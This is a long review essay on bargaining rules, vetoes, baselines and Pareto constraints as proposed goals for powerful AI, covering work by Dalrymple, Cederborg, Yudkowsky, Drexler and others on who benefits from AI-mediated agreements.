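Dong and colleagues tested their rules on five datasets, including 319 cases in which people judged four AI answers to an ethical question, nine political elections, and 60 cases from a survey about who should receive a kidney. In 50 of the AI cases and 37 of the kidney cases, a plain majority rule permitted options that a minority could have blocked under the basic rule. In all nine elections, the basic rule permitted an option that less than half of the voters accepted. The approval-weighted rule avoided both problems. Strict unanimity would often have permitted nothing, since only 175 of the 319 AI cases, and none of the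 elections or kidney cases, had an option that everyone accepted.

*Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026), also funded by ARIA, keeps the strict version. It studies how many questions it takes to find a lottery that every stakeholder accepts, or to show that there is none. Each stakeholder has a minimum standard, such as the performance of the system already in use, and answers only yes or no to each proposal. A lottery could send 90% of requests to a powerful but riskier model and 10% to a safer one. The table shows an example from the paper, where the lottery gives the three options probabilities of 25%, 60% and 15%.

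| Stakeholder | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Minimum | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| Second | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

Each option alone falls short of at least one stakeholder's minimum, but the lottery meets all three minimums. Mixing does not always help. If one stakeholder insists on at least a 60% chance of option 1 and another on at least a 60% chance of option 2, no lottery can satisfy both.

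The algorithm has no access to the utilities or the minimums, so it proposes a lottery and asks the stakeholders whether they accept it. When one refuses, it works out that stakeholder's full requirement by asking about each option separately, then mixing an option they reject with one they accept and varying the odds until the answer changes. Because expected utility changes in proportion to the odds, a few of these turning points are enough to determine every lottery the stakeholder would accept. The algorithm then proposes a lottery that meets all the requirements it has learned, and repeats the process until everyone accepts or no lottery can meet them. The number of questions has to grow with the number of stakeholders, but when there are many stakeholders and few options, a randomized version needs the full requirements of only a small fraction of the stakeholders.

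Here every stakeholder holds a veto, and nobody has to compare one stakeholder's utility with another's. But the method stops at the first lottery everyone accepts and has no rule for choosing a fairer one. It also cannot distinguish a stakeholder with a high minimum from one holding out for a better deal.

Neither paper puts a bargaining solver into a working AI system, and the programme around them has changed direction. Nora Ammann has succeeded Dalrymple, now a technical adviser, as director. In the new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann writes that international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely to come in time. ARIA has moved £18 million from training specialized models to building verification tools, and now prioritizes cybersecurity applications. Ammann still lists bargaining solutions among the programme's concerns, including when information about people's preferences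 is incomplete. Existing contracts for this work continue, and the programme ends in late 2027.

### One AI that bargains across worldviews

People who want the long-term future to go well by their own values might try to align a powerful AI with those values alone. In *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, John (2025) argues that they should prefer an AI that responds to everyone's values. Such an AI could find a Nash bargain across worldviews. It would estimate how good each possible future is according to each worldview, measure the gains over some baseline, and choose the future with the highest product of gains.

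John argues in part that a bargain hedges against moral error. If a single moral theory gains control and is wrong, everything of value may be destroyed, whereas a bargain gives each theory some influence. John also considers the possibility that value follows a power law, so that a few uses of resources are worth astronomically more than the rest. Suppose that, according to some worldview, the best use is worth a thousand times an ordinary one. If a bargain puts 1% of the world's resources to that best use, the result is worth ten times as much, by that worldview's standards, as putting all of them to ordinary use.

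This argument may not persuade someone who is confident in their values and close to power. If value rises in proportion to resources, a 5% chance of controlling everything has five times the expected value of a guaranteed 1% share. The argument is stronger for people with unusual values and little chance of winning, who would also get little from ordinary majority voting.

A strict Nash bargain gives each worldview something like a veto, because the AI may not choose a future that is worse than the baseline by any worldview's standards. However, the AI applies this veto using its own estimates, without asking anyone to consent. A designer could drop the requirement that every worldview gain and still favour those that have gained least, but then some people would be better off staying out of the bargain.

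The outcome also depends on who the bargainers are. If they are moral theories, a view with a billion followers may count for no more than one with a thousand, unless the designers weight the theories. Companies may also have little reason to build such an AI, because they mostly sell models that carry out customers' instructions, and customers may not want a model that puts a moral compromise ahead of their requests.

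### A bargaining agent for every citizen

Trade already reflects how strongly people want things, without a central system that weighs their worldviews. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, wants to use AI to extend trade. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict by a private deal if bargaining were cheap. In practice, finding everyone affected, negotiating with them and enforcing the result is expensive. Krier proposes giving each citizen a personal AI agent that knows their preferences and can make such deals almost instantly.

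In one example, the agent for a family whose child has asthma asks a high price for letting diesel trucks onto the street. A delivery company's agent then compares the cost of paying the residents with the cost of another route. If a neighbour is in labour and needs to reach hospital, the other agents drop their prices to clear the way. The system measures what people are willing to pay or accept rather than adding up their utilities, and each deal should leave its parties better off than they would be without it.

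Krier comes closest to a unanimity constraint in his example of a developer who wants to put up an ugly building. The developer's agent has to find a price that every homeowner accepts, so each homeowner starts with a veto. To stop any one of them from demanding a fortune, Krier suggests that homeowners form a bargaining club. Each privately states the lowest payment they would accept, and the software turns these figures into a single offer that pays everyone the same amount. He argues that homeowners would not gain by exaggerating, because doing so risks preventing the deal without raising their own payment.

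If every homeowner still has to agree, one of them may be able to raise a common price by overstating the minimum they would accept. Suppose three homeowners would accept $20,000, $30,000 and $50,000. A common price has to be at least $50,000, so the third homeowner can raise it by claiming to need $60,000, as long as the developer can still afford the deal.

Krier proposes further remedies for holdouts. A homeowner who claims that a property is worth $10 million to block a project would pay tax on that value, and people who habitually overbid might lose voting weight. A coalition that vetoes a project would have to compensate the wider public for the benefits it loses, such as cheaper housing. Because these measures make blocking expensive, the homeowners no longer hold a veto in the ordinary sense.

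Krier wants agents to use equal votes for community values and willingness to pay for commercial matters. He does not say who decides which kind of issue is at stake. He lists neighbourhood character among the community values, but then treats the ugly building as "a simple matter of economics". The classification matters because residents can outvote a rich developer if votes are equal, but the developer can buy their consent if willingness to pay decides.

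Krier excludes catastrophic risks from bargaining, since someone who intends to release a pathogen does not want a deal. He leaves those risks to the state, which would also enforce contracts. Politics and existing law would settle the default rights from which bargaining begins, such as whether a factory may pollute or its neighbours have a right to clean air. He acknowledges that this choice affects who ends up richer and sometimes which deal the parties reach. A poor farmer who starts with the right to clean air may sell it cheaply because he needs money now, even though he could never have afforded to buy it had he started without it.

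## Improvement compared with what, and for whom

Whether Krier's farmer sells his clean air or has to buy it depends on whether the law first gave him the right to it. Every improvement constraint likewise depends on a baseline that someone has to choose, because "better off" has no meaning without one. A utility scale doesn't supply this baseline, because its zero and unit are both arbitrary.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, call the baseline in a bargain by its usual name, the "disagreement point", because it normally represents what happens if the talks fail. The baseline rules out some agreements and also affects each party's bargaining strength. A party that gains little from agreement is in a stronger position, since it loses little by walking away.

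### Four possible baselines

So far, the bank, the retailer and the airline have measured their gains from zero. Suppose that zero is their position today, and that criminals are turning to airlines, so the airline will end up 4 units worse off than it is now if nobody builds a new security system. The bank could build a decent system alone, worth 5 units to it, but neither of the others could build one alone. The table shows four baselines and the options that improve on each, including lotteries between A and B.

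| Baseline | Bank | Retailer | Airline | Improvements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present state | 0 | 0 | 0 | B, C, lotteries with up to a 40% chance of A |
| Expected future without the AI | 0 | 0 | −4 | A, B, C, every lottery |
| Acting alone | 5 | 0 | −4 | A, C, lotteries with at least a 17% chance of A |
| Random dictator | 8 | 7.7 | −1.3 | None |

Using the present state as the baseline favours whoever would otherwise become worse off. It lets the airline refuse A, although A (a loss of 3) would hurt it less than the coming attacks. But it doesn't protect gains that are already on the way. If medicine is going to cure a patient's disease in five years, and an AI's policy prevents the cure, the patient is no worse off than today. This baseline can also rule out every policy when some decline is unavoidable. If even the policy best for the airline left it at −1, no policy would count as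 an improvement.

Using the expected future without the AI as the baseline favours people with good prospects, such as the patient. It seems the right comparison for judging how the AI has affected someone, because it leaves out changes that would have happened anyway. But somebody has to forecast a future that will never happen, and every principal has a reason to describe its own prospects as good.

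A baseline of what each party could get by acting alone favours the strong. The bank can now reject B, which gives it only 4, and the airline is no longer protected against A. This baseline has the large advantage of giving every party a reason to join. A powerful state may stay out if the designers ignore its strength, but taking that strength into account lets the state profit from its ability to coerce others.

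A party's fallback may also change during the talks. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, gives the example of someone who hears an unacceptable threat in a business negotiation and has the other side arrested instead of going home. Nash wrote about this limitation of his bargaining solution in 1953, three years after proposing it. Critch argues that a fallback stays fixed only if something protects it, such as a wall, a border or a social convention against threats. People can walk away from a deal, for example, because they have a home where others leave them alone.

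Without that protection, the baseline can reward threats. Diffractor's *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* gives an example using a rule called the cooperative-competitive value, under which each side's fallback is whatever maximizes its own payoff minus the other side's. Suppose one player acquires a weapon that costs nothing to use and that the other would pay $1,000 to avoid. The rule lets the first player collect $500 for not using it, so everyone has a reason to invent more harmful weapons, even if nobody ever uses them.

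Diffractor suggests accepting only fallbacks that each side would choose if the talks failed, given what the other side was doing. A side then gains no bargaining advantage from a weapon it would have no reason of its own to fire. But a game often has many such pairs of fallbacks, with no principled way to choose among them, and Diffractor has no satisfactory version for more than two players. A commenter on the post also objects that if the parties reach agreement, nobody learns what the conflict would have been like, so nobody can check the baseline.

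The random dictator baseline gives each principal the same chance of deciding everything, so it requires no forecasts and doesn't depend on military strength. Among the three companies, it favours the bank and the retailer, which both want A. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list it among several natural baselines for a person who is torn between moral theories. Theories don't literally negotiate, so there is no fact about what they would do without a deal, and a baseline has to be chosen by whether it gives sensible results.

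### How the baseline changes the bargain

When many policies improve on the baseline, a bargaining solution selects one. The Nash solution is the policy that maximizes

(U₁ − d₁) × (U₂ − d₂) × … × (Uₙ − dₙ),

where U₁ is the first party's expected utility under the policy, d₁ is its utility at the baseline, and no factor may be negative. Doubling the units on one party's scale doubles every product and leaves the ranking unchanged, so the rule needs no comparison of utility between people. It responds to proportional changes. Halving one party's gain is worthwhile only if another party's gain more than doubles.

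The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975, uses each party's largest possible gain, meaning the most it could gain without pushing anyone else below the baseline. For two parties, the solution is the Pareto-optimal outcome that gives both the same fraction of their largest gain. With three or more parties, there may be no such outcome, and one common extension makes the smallest fraction as large as possible. With the present state as the baseline, Nash's rule gives the three companies a lottery with about a 9% chance of A, and the extended Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives them one with about a 13% chance.

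Both rules can reverse their choice when the baseline changes. A reader of John's proposal for a bargain across worldviews gave an example in which one worldview counts all suffering, while the other is local and gives almost no weight to suffering elsewhere. Compared with the status quo, option P gives them gains of 2 and 10, and option Q gives them 4 and 6. If the baseline is the worst possible outcome instead, every gain grows by 10,000 for the first worldview and by 2 for the second.

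| Baseline | Product for P | Product for Q | Nash's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 2 × 10 = 20 | 4 × 6 = 24 | Q |
| Worst possible outcome | 10,002 × 12 = 120,024 | 10,004 × 8 = 80,032 | P |

P and Q are the same under both baselines. Under the first baseline, Q doubles the first worldview's gain, which outweighs what the second loses. Under the second baseline, the same two units raise the first worldview's gain by only 0.02%, while P still gives the second worldview 50% more than Q does. The worldview that cares most about catastrophe loses influence when the baseline is a catastrophe, because by its own standards almost any outcome is already a huge improvement.

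The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule also favors P more when the baseline drops from the status quo to the worst outcome. If the AI can draw lots between P and Q, the rule gives Q a 56% chance with the status quo as baseline, and each worldview gets 78% of its largest gain. With the worst outcome as baseline, Q's chance falls below 0.1%. An equally weighted sum selects P with either baseline, because moving the baseline adds the same amount to both totals. Measured from the status quo, those totals are 12 for P and 10 for Q. A designer who replaces the sum with a bargaining rule no longer has to choose the unit of each scale, but must choose its zero, which is also arbitrary.

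### Random dictators and people who want others harmed

The random-dictator baseline has a more serious defect, which emerged from a proposal by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky for governing a superintelligence. As Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes it, the AI would do roughly what most people alive today would agree they wanted if they knew what it knew, could consider all the arguments and understood themselves better. Where they would still disagree, one version settles the matter through an imaginary parliament in which every person has a delegate.

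The philosopher Nick Bostrom devised the parliament to handle one person's moral uncertainty. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) sets out the rules in detail. Each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to how much the person believes it. The delegates bargain and then vote, believing that a lottery will pick the winner and that each option's chance equals its share of the votes. In fact, the option with the most votes wins. The false belief is meant to protect minorities, because a bloc with 51% of the seats would have no reason to concede anything if it knew that the majority would win.

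Newberry and Ord distinguish this from a random dictatorship because the delegates bargain first and can vote for a compromise. But if the delegates find no compromise, each votes for their own favourite, and the lottery they expect amounts to a random dictatorship. Every delegate judges a deal against that baseline.

Thomas Cederborg, who analyses proposed goals for superintelligent AI, argues that this baseline would be disastrous if the delegates represented people instead of theories. He grants that each delegate represents their person perfectly, and his argument has five premises.

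1. Without a deal, every person's favourite outcome has a chance of winning equal to its share of the votes.
2. A small group wants everyone else to suffer as much as possible. Its members are sincere, like people who believe that heretics deserve eternal torture, and are not bluffing to get a better deal.
3. A superintelligence could invent suffering so extreme that, for everyone else, even a small chance of it is worse than the certainty of some lesser punishment.
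4. The group would trade its small chance of inflicting the worst punishment for a large chance of the lesser one.
5. The other delegates have to prevent the worst punishment on the best terms they can get, and the group will accept nothing milder.

The delegates therefore agree to the lesser punishment, which may be horrific as long as the AI could have devised something far worse. The more harm a group wants to do, the more the others will concede to stop it. The argument doesn't depend on religion. A spiteful person who would settle for an extra share of distant galaxies could demand a larger share if they wanted to inflict a worse punishment.

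Yudkowsky illustrated this with numbers in a note he added to Arbital in 2023. Suppose 1% of people would create Hell for everyone but themselves, and the other 99% would choose Heaven for everyone. If Heaven has a value of 1, nothing has a value of 0 and Hell has a value of −100, the expected utility of the random dictator for someone in the 99% is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01. Because this is slightly worse than nothing, a deal that gives the 1% every resource in the universe and leaves the 99% with nothing counts as an improvement for the 99%.

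He conceded that Cederborg had given "more-than-sufficient reason not to start from random-dictator as a negotiation baseline". He added that anyone who could not reliably spot the problem, possibly including himself, was not smart enough to carry out his proposal.

How much the 1% would take depends on how easily the others can buy them off. Suppose the 1% value Hell for everyone else at 1 and Heaven for everyone else at 0, and each ordinary person's utility falls in proportion to the resources the 1% take. The table shows the share the 1% get under Nash's rule, with one factor in the product for each person.

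| Value the group puts on owning everything | Share if the baseline is nothing | Share if the baseline is a random dictator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 11% |
| 0.02 | 1% | 51% |
| 0.01 | 1% | practically 100% |

People who would enjoy galaxies as much as cruelty only double their share, while those who care about almost nothing except cruelty get almost everything, because only an enormous share of resources makes up for losing their 1% chance of creating Hell. A different bargaining rule would not fix this. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives the group about half of all resources even in the first row, with either baseline, because its result does not depend on how many people are on each side.

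Such people may not exist. The AI would consult people as they would be after learning more and thinking longer, and Arbital gives the example of someone who wants revenge on a rival family but could be talked out of it. Perhaps nobody's hatred would survive that process. But the argument works even if very few people stay hateful, provided a superintelligence can do enough harm. If Hell is 100,000 times as bad as Heaven is good, one such person in 100,000 would lower everyone else's baseline to about zero. The imbalance between Hell and Heaven matters more than the number of fanatics. For minds that could be as happy as they could be miserable, a 1% chance of Hell would lower the baseline only from 1 to 0.98.

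### Possible repairs

One response is to drop the imaginary lottery and let the majority decide. That would take leverage away from the fanatics, but also from every other minority. Cederborg points out that a united 51% could have the AI torment the other 49%, even if the majority cared only slightly about doing so. In ordinary politics, such a majority would risk a civil war, but a superintelligence could remove that risk.

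Another option is to change the baseline. If the random dictator may choose only Pareto improvements, as Dalrymple proposes, the fanatics can no longer threaten anyone with Hell. Nash's rule would still give their cruelty some weight. Suppose that in the simple model, with nothing as the baseline, the 1% care only about making others suffer. The rule then gives Hell a chance of about one in 10,000 and Heaven the rest, whereas the random dictator gives Hell a chance of one in 100. To remove that chance, the designer has to apply the constraint ex post. The fanatics then gain nothing, and they can veto a happy world for heretics if they think it is worse than the present one. Cederborg goes further and argues that in any large population no policy would count as a Pareto improvement.

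Diffractor's requirement that fallbacks be sincere doesn't help here, because it excludes people who threaten harm for advantage, whereas Cederborg's fanatics really would choose to do the harm. Basing each party's fallback on what it could achieve alone is a better defence, because 1% of the population cannot create Hell without a superintelligence. That defence fails if the group controls one.

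The designers could also exclude the fanatics. Few people would object in the extreme case, but somebody would have to choose whom to exclude, and the proposal is appealing partly because it doesn't let its designers decide whose values count. Arbital presents it as something that people who disagree about morality could all accept in advance. They would have less reason to accept it if each had to worry about being excluded.

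Cederborg would rather exclude some preferences than exclude people. Under this rule, the AI considers a preference about a person, say Steve, only if it expresses concern for Steve's well-being or Steve approves of the AI considering it. The AI then ignores a wish to torture Steve, and his delegate doesn't have to make concessions to prevent the torture. The rule also protects people from milder interference. In one of Cederborg's examples, Dave likes to crack his knuckles and everyone else would like him to stop wanting to. An AI that carried out the will of the group would alter Dave's mind, which the rule prevents.

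This repair addresses the source of the problem by removing the worst punishment from the bargaining, whatever the baseline. The drawback is that many ordinary moral views are also preferences about other people. For example, a victim may want an attacker to go to prison, and the attacker is unlikely to approve. The filter also depends on wording. Cederborg's fanatics think that an AI which spares heretics is itself immoral, so they could describe their wish as a preference about the AI's conduct rather than about Steve. Someone has to decide what a preference is really about, and whoever does so would have a great deal of power.

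### People outside the deal

A baseline protects only those whose utilities the AI measures against it, so the choice of principals can matter as much as the choice of baseline. If the second worldview in the example of options P and Q is registered as two parties with identical views, and the status quo is still the baseline, the product for P becomes 2 × 10 × 10 = 200 and the product for Q becomes 4 × 6 × 6 = 144. The choice then switches from Q to P. A state could gain in the same way by having its provinces admitted as separate principals.

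Greaves and Cotton-Barratt avoid this with a version of Nash's rule that raises each party's gain to a power, which acts as that party's bargaining weight. If the two halves each get a power of one half, splitting makes no difference. But the designer has to choose the powers, which brings back the problem of choosing weights.

Those who are not principals are in a worse position. Suppose the companies' security system works by making their networks harder to attack than a nearby hospital's, and the criminals move on to the hospital. All three companies gain and accept the policy, so it meets both a Pareto constraint and a unanimity constraint, even though patients die. Two states could likewise agree on a joint AI that benefits both and harms a third. Future generations and animals cannot take part in such talks at all.

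Designers can exclude outsiders and rely on principals who care about them. Arbital takes this approach to animals. Hardly anyone would gain much from hurting animals in a world with superintelligence, so a small minority that strongly opposes it should be able to prevent it by concentrating its influence on that issue. This requires no extra negotiation. But a rule that gives small groups more say over whatever they feel most strongly about works equally well for people who want to hurt others, which is why Cederborg's fanatics also succeed.

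Protection of this kind can also disappear when the membership changes. Newberry and Ord describe Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. In her moral parliament, 40% of the delegates care only about human welfare, 30% care about vertebrates too, 10% care about all animals, and 20% forbid pork. Newberry and Ord expect the curry to win, because no delegate strongly objects to it. The clams have no delegate, and only the 10% who care about all animals bargain on their behalf. Without those delegates, the linguine would beat the curry, since none of the three remaining groups ranks the linguine lower and two rank it higher.

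Counting outsiders as principals gives them a claim that doesn't depend on anyone's sympathy. But somebody must then speak for those who cannot speak for themselves and decide how many shares they get. There are several times as many chickens as people, so a Nash product with one factor per creature would mostly reflect the interests of chickens. Future people raise a different problem, because which of them will ever exist depends partly on what the AI does, and it is unclear what baseline applies to someone who would not have existed without the deal. Each additional principal also adds a possible veto, so protecting the hospital in this way makes negotiation harder for the companies.

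The remaining option is to protect outsiders with side constraints, rules that the principals may not bargain away. These rules might follow what Critch calls boundaries. A person's skin, a family's fence, a computer network's firewall and a national border all separate a living system from its surroundings, and others may cross them only with permission. An AI could respect the hospital's firewall without estimating anyone's utility or making the hospital a principal.

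But a rule against crossing boundaries would permit what the companies' system does, because it makes the hospital the easiest target left without breaking into the hospital's network. A broader rule against making anyone outside the deal worse off would forbid this, but it would also stop a company from winning customers from a rival. If the designers allow exceptions for harms like that, they have to decide which harms outsiders must put up with, and the outsiders have no say.

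## When no policy improves things for everyone

Making the hospital a principal would protect it, but adding a principal can shrink, and never enlarge, the set of policies that leave everyone better off. Whether any such policy remains depends on how much there is to share and on what people want for one another.

### The case for plenty

In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2018) argues that advanced AI could make shared gains so large that fighting over them would be foolish. He asks what would happen if humanity's resources grew a thousandfold, and he calls outcomes in which all parties gain a great deal "Paretotopia". In one of his illustrations, billionaires remain the richest and build starships, while the poorest people on Earth have orbital spacecraft.

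In his model, two parties divide a stock of resources. A party's utility rises with the logarithm of what it holds, so every doubling adds the same utility. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 adds as much as going from $100 million to $200 million.

Suppose the parties start with half each and the total grows by a factor of G. If they keep splitting it equally, each gains ln G in log utility. A party that takes 90% holds 1.8 times its equal share, so it gains ln G + ln 1.8. The extra ln 1.8 is about 0.59 whatever G is, but the gain the party risks by fighting grows with G. If a failed grab leaves it with only its starting amount, the attempt is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above ln G ÷ (ln G + 0.59).

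| Growth in resources | Gain with 50% | Gain with 90% | Gain with 10% | Chance of success a grab needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.41 | 0.99 | −1.20 | 41% |
| 10 times | 2.30 | 2.89 | 0.69 | 80% |
| 1,000 times | 6.91 | 7.50 | 5.30 | 92% |

A party whose share of resources falls from 50% to 10% ends up much worse off if total resources grow by half, but has 200 times what it started with if they grow a thousandfold.

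These thresholds depend on how much the loser keeps. If the loser of a struggle still received 10% of the enlarged total, a grab would need a 73% chance of success at any rate of growth, because growth would add the same utility to every outcome. Growth therefore discourages fighting only if fighting puts the growth at risk. Drexler thinks it would, and he mentions global destruction as a possible result.

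In a 2024 article, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, he adds that the parties must effectively face a single decision about the whole expansion. Growth of 50% repeated about seventeen times also yields a thousandfold increase, but a party that could make a new grab at each step, risking only that step's gain, would need just a 41% chance of success each time.

The argument is also much weaker for a party whose utility rises in proportion to its resources. Such a party needs a 29% chance of success when resources grow by half and a 56% chance when they grow a thousandfold, and further growth never raises the threshold above that. *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, suggests that such preferences may become more common as people get richer. Once people have satisfied the wants that take little money, they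 may turn to wants that can absorb any amount. Growing wealth could therefore increase the number of parties that it fails to pacify.

Drexler acknowledges that some people value their rank, and growth cannot put everyone at the top. He thinks high living standards for all would soften this conflict to some degree, but he calls the value people place on power over others "problematic". He also recognises the fear that a neighbour will use its new resources to attack. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later summary of his views, he writes that abundance "addresses motivation; it doesn't address security". For security, he proposes defences that work even against a richer rival and inspections that reveal threats without exposing other secrets.

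*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey of proposals like Drexler's, points out further gaps in them. The parties have to believe in the coming growth early enough to act on it, and they may compete for advantage just before it arrives. Some goods, such as a holy site that two groups claim, do not grow at all. The usual proposal for these goods is a lottery, but its supporters have not explained who would run it or make the loser accept the result.

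### The case for emptiness

Drexler defines a Paretotopian outcome as one in which "(almost) everyone" is better off than today and "(almost) no one" is worse off. Thomas Cederborg thinks no outcome could meet this definition without the word "almost". In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), he argues that whatever a powerful AI does, even if it doesn't act, will make things worse for someone in a large population.

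Cederborg had set out the reasoning earlier in a discussion under Dalrymple's *A list of core AI safety problems*. Dalrymple proposes allowing only Pareto improvements on a world without superintelligence, which stops fanatics from having heretics tortured. Cederborg replied that this rule also lets the fanatics veto everything else.

Suppose Gregg believes that any AI able to punish heretics has a duty to do so. He would rather have no superintelligence than one that neglects this duty, and no share of the galaxies would change his mind. Suppose also that some heretic would be worse off under the punishment than in a world without superintelligence. If the AI punishes the heretic, it makes the heretic worse off, and if it doesn't, it makes Gregg worse off. Switching the AI on and having it do nothing also fails, because that leaves the heretic unpunished. As long as the constraint counts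 both people's preferences in full, no policy can satisfy it.

In a stronger version, Gregg and another believer, Jeff, disagree about who is a heretic, and everyone alive is a heretic to at least one of them. If each objects to any improvement in the life of someone he considers a heretic, the AI cannot improve anyone's life without making things worse for Gregg or Jeff.

Such people may be extremely rare, but the argument works even if only one or two exist. If each of eight billion people independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of holding Gregg's view, the chance that nobody held it would be about 1 in 3,000.

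A lottery can sometimes benefit everyone in expectation even when no single outcome does. Suppose Gregg gains 1 if the AI punishes the heretic and loses 1 if it doesn't, while the heretic loses 5 if punished and otherwise gains 10 from a prosperous life. An AI that punishes the heretic with a probability of 60% gives Gregg an expected gain of 0.2 and the heretic an expected gain of 1. This is a Pareto improvement ex ante, although the heretic will probably be punished. No such lottery exists if the product of the two losses exceeds the product of the two gains, or if the constraint applies ex post. Gregg might also think an AI that leaves justice to chance is unethical.

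The weakest premise seems to be that nothing can compensate Gregg. In ordinary life, people with fierce beliefs trade with those they condemn. But a milder form of resentment can also rule out every policy that improves things for everyone. Suppose Gregg minds each unit of resources that someone else gains as much as losing a unit himself. If the AI gives the rest of humanity n units, it can compensate him by giving him n units too. Now suppose Jeff feels the same way, and the AI gives Gregg x units and Jeff y. Gregg's net gain is x − y − n, and Jeff's is y − x − n. These sum to −2n, so at least one of them loses whenever the rest of humanity gains anything.

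Even weak resentment can make it impossible to compensate everyone. If each resentful person minds another's gain only 1% as much as an equal loss of their own, 101 such people are enough. Greater wealth does not help, because it gives them more to resent. Concern for status, the first of Drexler's caveats, can work this way, so ordinary envy might leave no policy that improves things for everyone, even without religious fanatics.

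### Three replies and what they give up

These preferences might not survive reflection. Gregg may want heretics punished only because he is mistaken about what a god commands, and the extrapolation in Yudkowsky's proposal would correct that mistake. Cederborg answers that for some people, not wanting a wicked agent in charge is a basic value rather than a conclusion from facts, so new facts would not change it. Forethought gives a more general reason for doubt. If there are no moral truths to discover, people could reach different views after reflection, because each would have to decide how much weight to give their first intuitions, which arguments to find persuasive and how far to move from their starting point.

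Reflection would also have to change everyone like Gregg. Designers could choose a method of extrapolation that guarantees this, but they would then be deciding the outcome themselves. Gregg might be horrified by the person the method turned him into. That person's acceptance could hardly count as Gregg's consent, so this reply weakens the main appeal of a unanimity constraint.

A second reply is to discount preferences about other people's lives. One version is Cederborg's rule in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, which lets Steve keep hostile preferences about himself out of the AI's calculations. Economists often do something similar implicitly when they call a tax reform a Pareto improvement without asking whether anyone would resent other people's gains.

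This gives up the claim that the AI benefits everyone by their own standards, since Gregg is worse off by his and the AI overrules him. It can even lead to an outcome that everyone likes less than another, as the economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 with an example about a shocking novel. A prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it himself than let an eager reader enjoy it. The eager reader wants to read it, but would be even happier if the prude had to. If the AI counts only each person's wishes about his own reading, the eager reader gets the book, although both would have preferred that the prude get it.

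Some conflicts also escape the filter because they aren't about other people. Cederborg imagines two followers of ancient Egyptian religion, Intef and Ahmose. Builders once took apart an older temple and used its stones for a newer one, which is now also in ruins. Intef believes that anyone with the power to rebuild the older temple must do so, Ahmose believes the same of the newer one, and both need the same stones. Neither wishes anybody harm, and most people would be content with either temple. But if each would rather have no superintelligence than one that doesn't rebuild his temple, the set is empty again. Designers could also exclude preferences about sacred objects or the AI's own character, but each exclusion removes something people sincerely care about.

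The third reply is that benefiting almost everyone is good enough. Dalrymple's "as close as possible" allows this, as do Drexler's brackets. But a policy that benefits 99.9% of eight billion people can harm the other eight million. Those eight million might be people like Gregg, who are harmed by having to live in a world they disapprove of, but they could just as easily be the heretics.

Cederborg shows how this could happen with just two people. One thinks that half of humanity deserves punishment, and the other is an altruist who wants life to be as good as possible on average. The policies that both prefer to a world without superintelligence make life much worse for the condemned half and much better for everyone else. If life without superintelligence would have been grim, the altruist may accept terrible treatment of the condemned half in exchange for a higher average.

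So "almost everyone" needs a second rule that limits how much anyone outside the majority may lose, and designers have to decide what counts as a loss. If Gregg's distress at an unpunished heretic counts in full, the limit may again rule out every policy. Even designers who would rather rely on the third reply will therefore probably find it hard to avoid discounting preferences about others at least somewhat.

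### How vetoes scale

A unanimity constraint becomes harder to satisfy as the group grows, even without anyone like Gregg. If each of n principals independently objects to a proposal with probability p, the proposal passes with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With 100 principals who each have a 1% chance of objecting, it passes 37% of the time. With 10,000 principals who each have a 0.1% chance, it passes about once in 22,000 attempts. A proposal put to eight billion people would have an even chance of passing only if each person's chance of objecting were below one in 11 billion.

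Real objections are rarely independent, which often makes unanimity easier to reach. If the 100 principals belong to ten blocs of ten and the members of each bloc always agree, there are effectively only ten vetoes, and the proposal passes 90% of the time. The designers can also try again. If they put five unrelated proposals to the 100 independent principals, there is about a 90% chance that at least one passes. Repeated attempts help when people object to details that a new draft can change, but not when a principal objects to every powerful AI.

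When no proposal passes, the status quo continues, even though nobody had to consent to it. This gives those who benefit from the status quo an advantage over those who want to change it. For example, a factory that already pollutes a river can veto a clean-up that would cut its profits, but the villagers downstream cannot veto the pollution. *Mapping Positive Visions* raises a related worry that bargains between unequal parties may be efficient but unfair. If powerful groups use a head start to lock in their advantages, other groups do not catch up, even with rapid growth for everyone.

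Vetoes can also entrench mistakes. Suppose all 100 principals accept a policy that turns out to harm 99 of them and benefit one. If repeal also requires unanimity, the one who benefits can block it. An expiry date would avoid this, because the policy would need everyone's agreement to continue. But the principals would risk losing a good policy each time it came up for renewal.

### Holdouts and compensation

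The usual remedy for a sincere objection is to compensate the party that objects. Suppose the gains and losses of the bank, the retailer and the airline are in millions of dollars. Under policy A, the bank and the retailer each gain 10 and the airline loses 3. If the bank then pays the airline 3 and the retailer pays the airline 2, the three companies end up with 7, 8 and 2. Each company does at least as well as it would under policy B, so the airline no longer has a reason to veto A.

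People can compensate each other with concessions instead of money. Forethought describes "moral trade", in which people with different values each give up what matters less to them. Suppose most people want a pleasant and fairly familiar utopia, while a minority wants to create as much well-being as possible across the universe. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave every other reachable galaxy to the minority, and both would get nearly everything they hoped for. Advanced AI could make such trades easier by finding them, negotiating them with little effort and enforcing the contracts.

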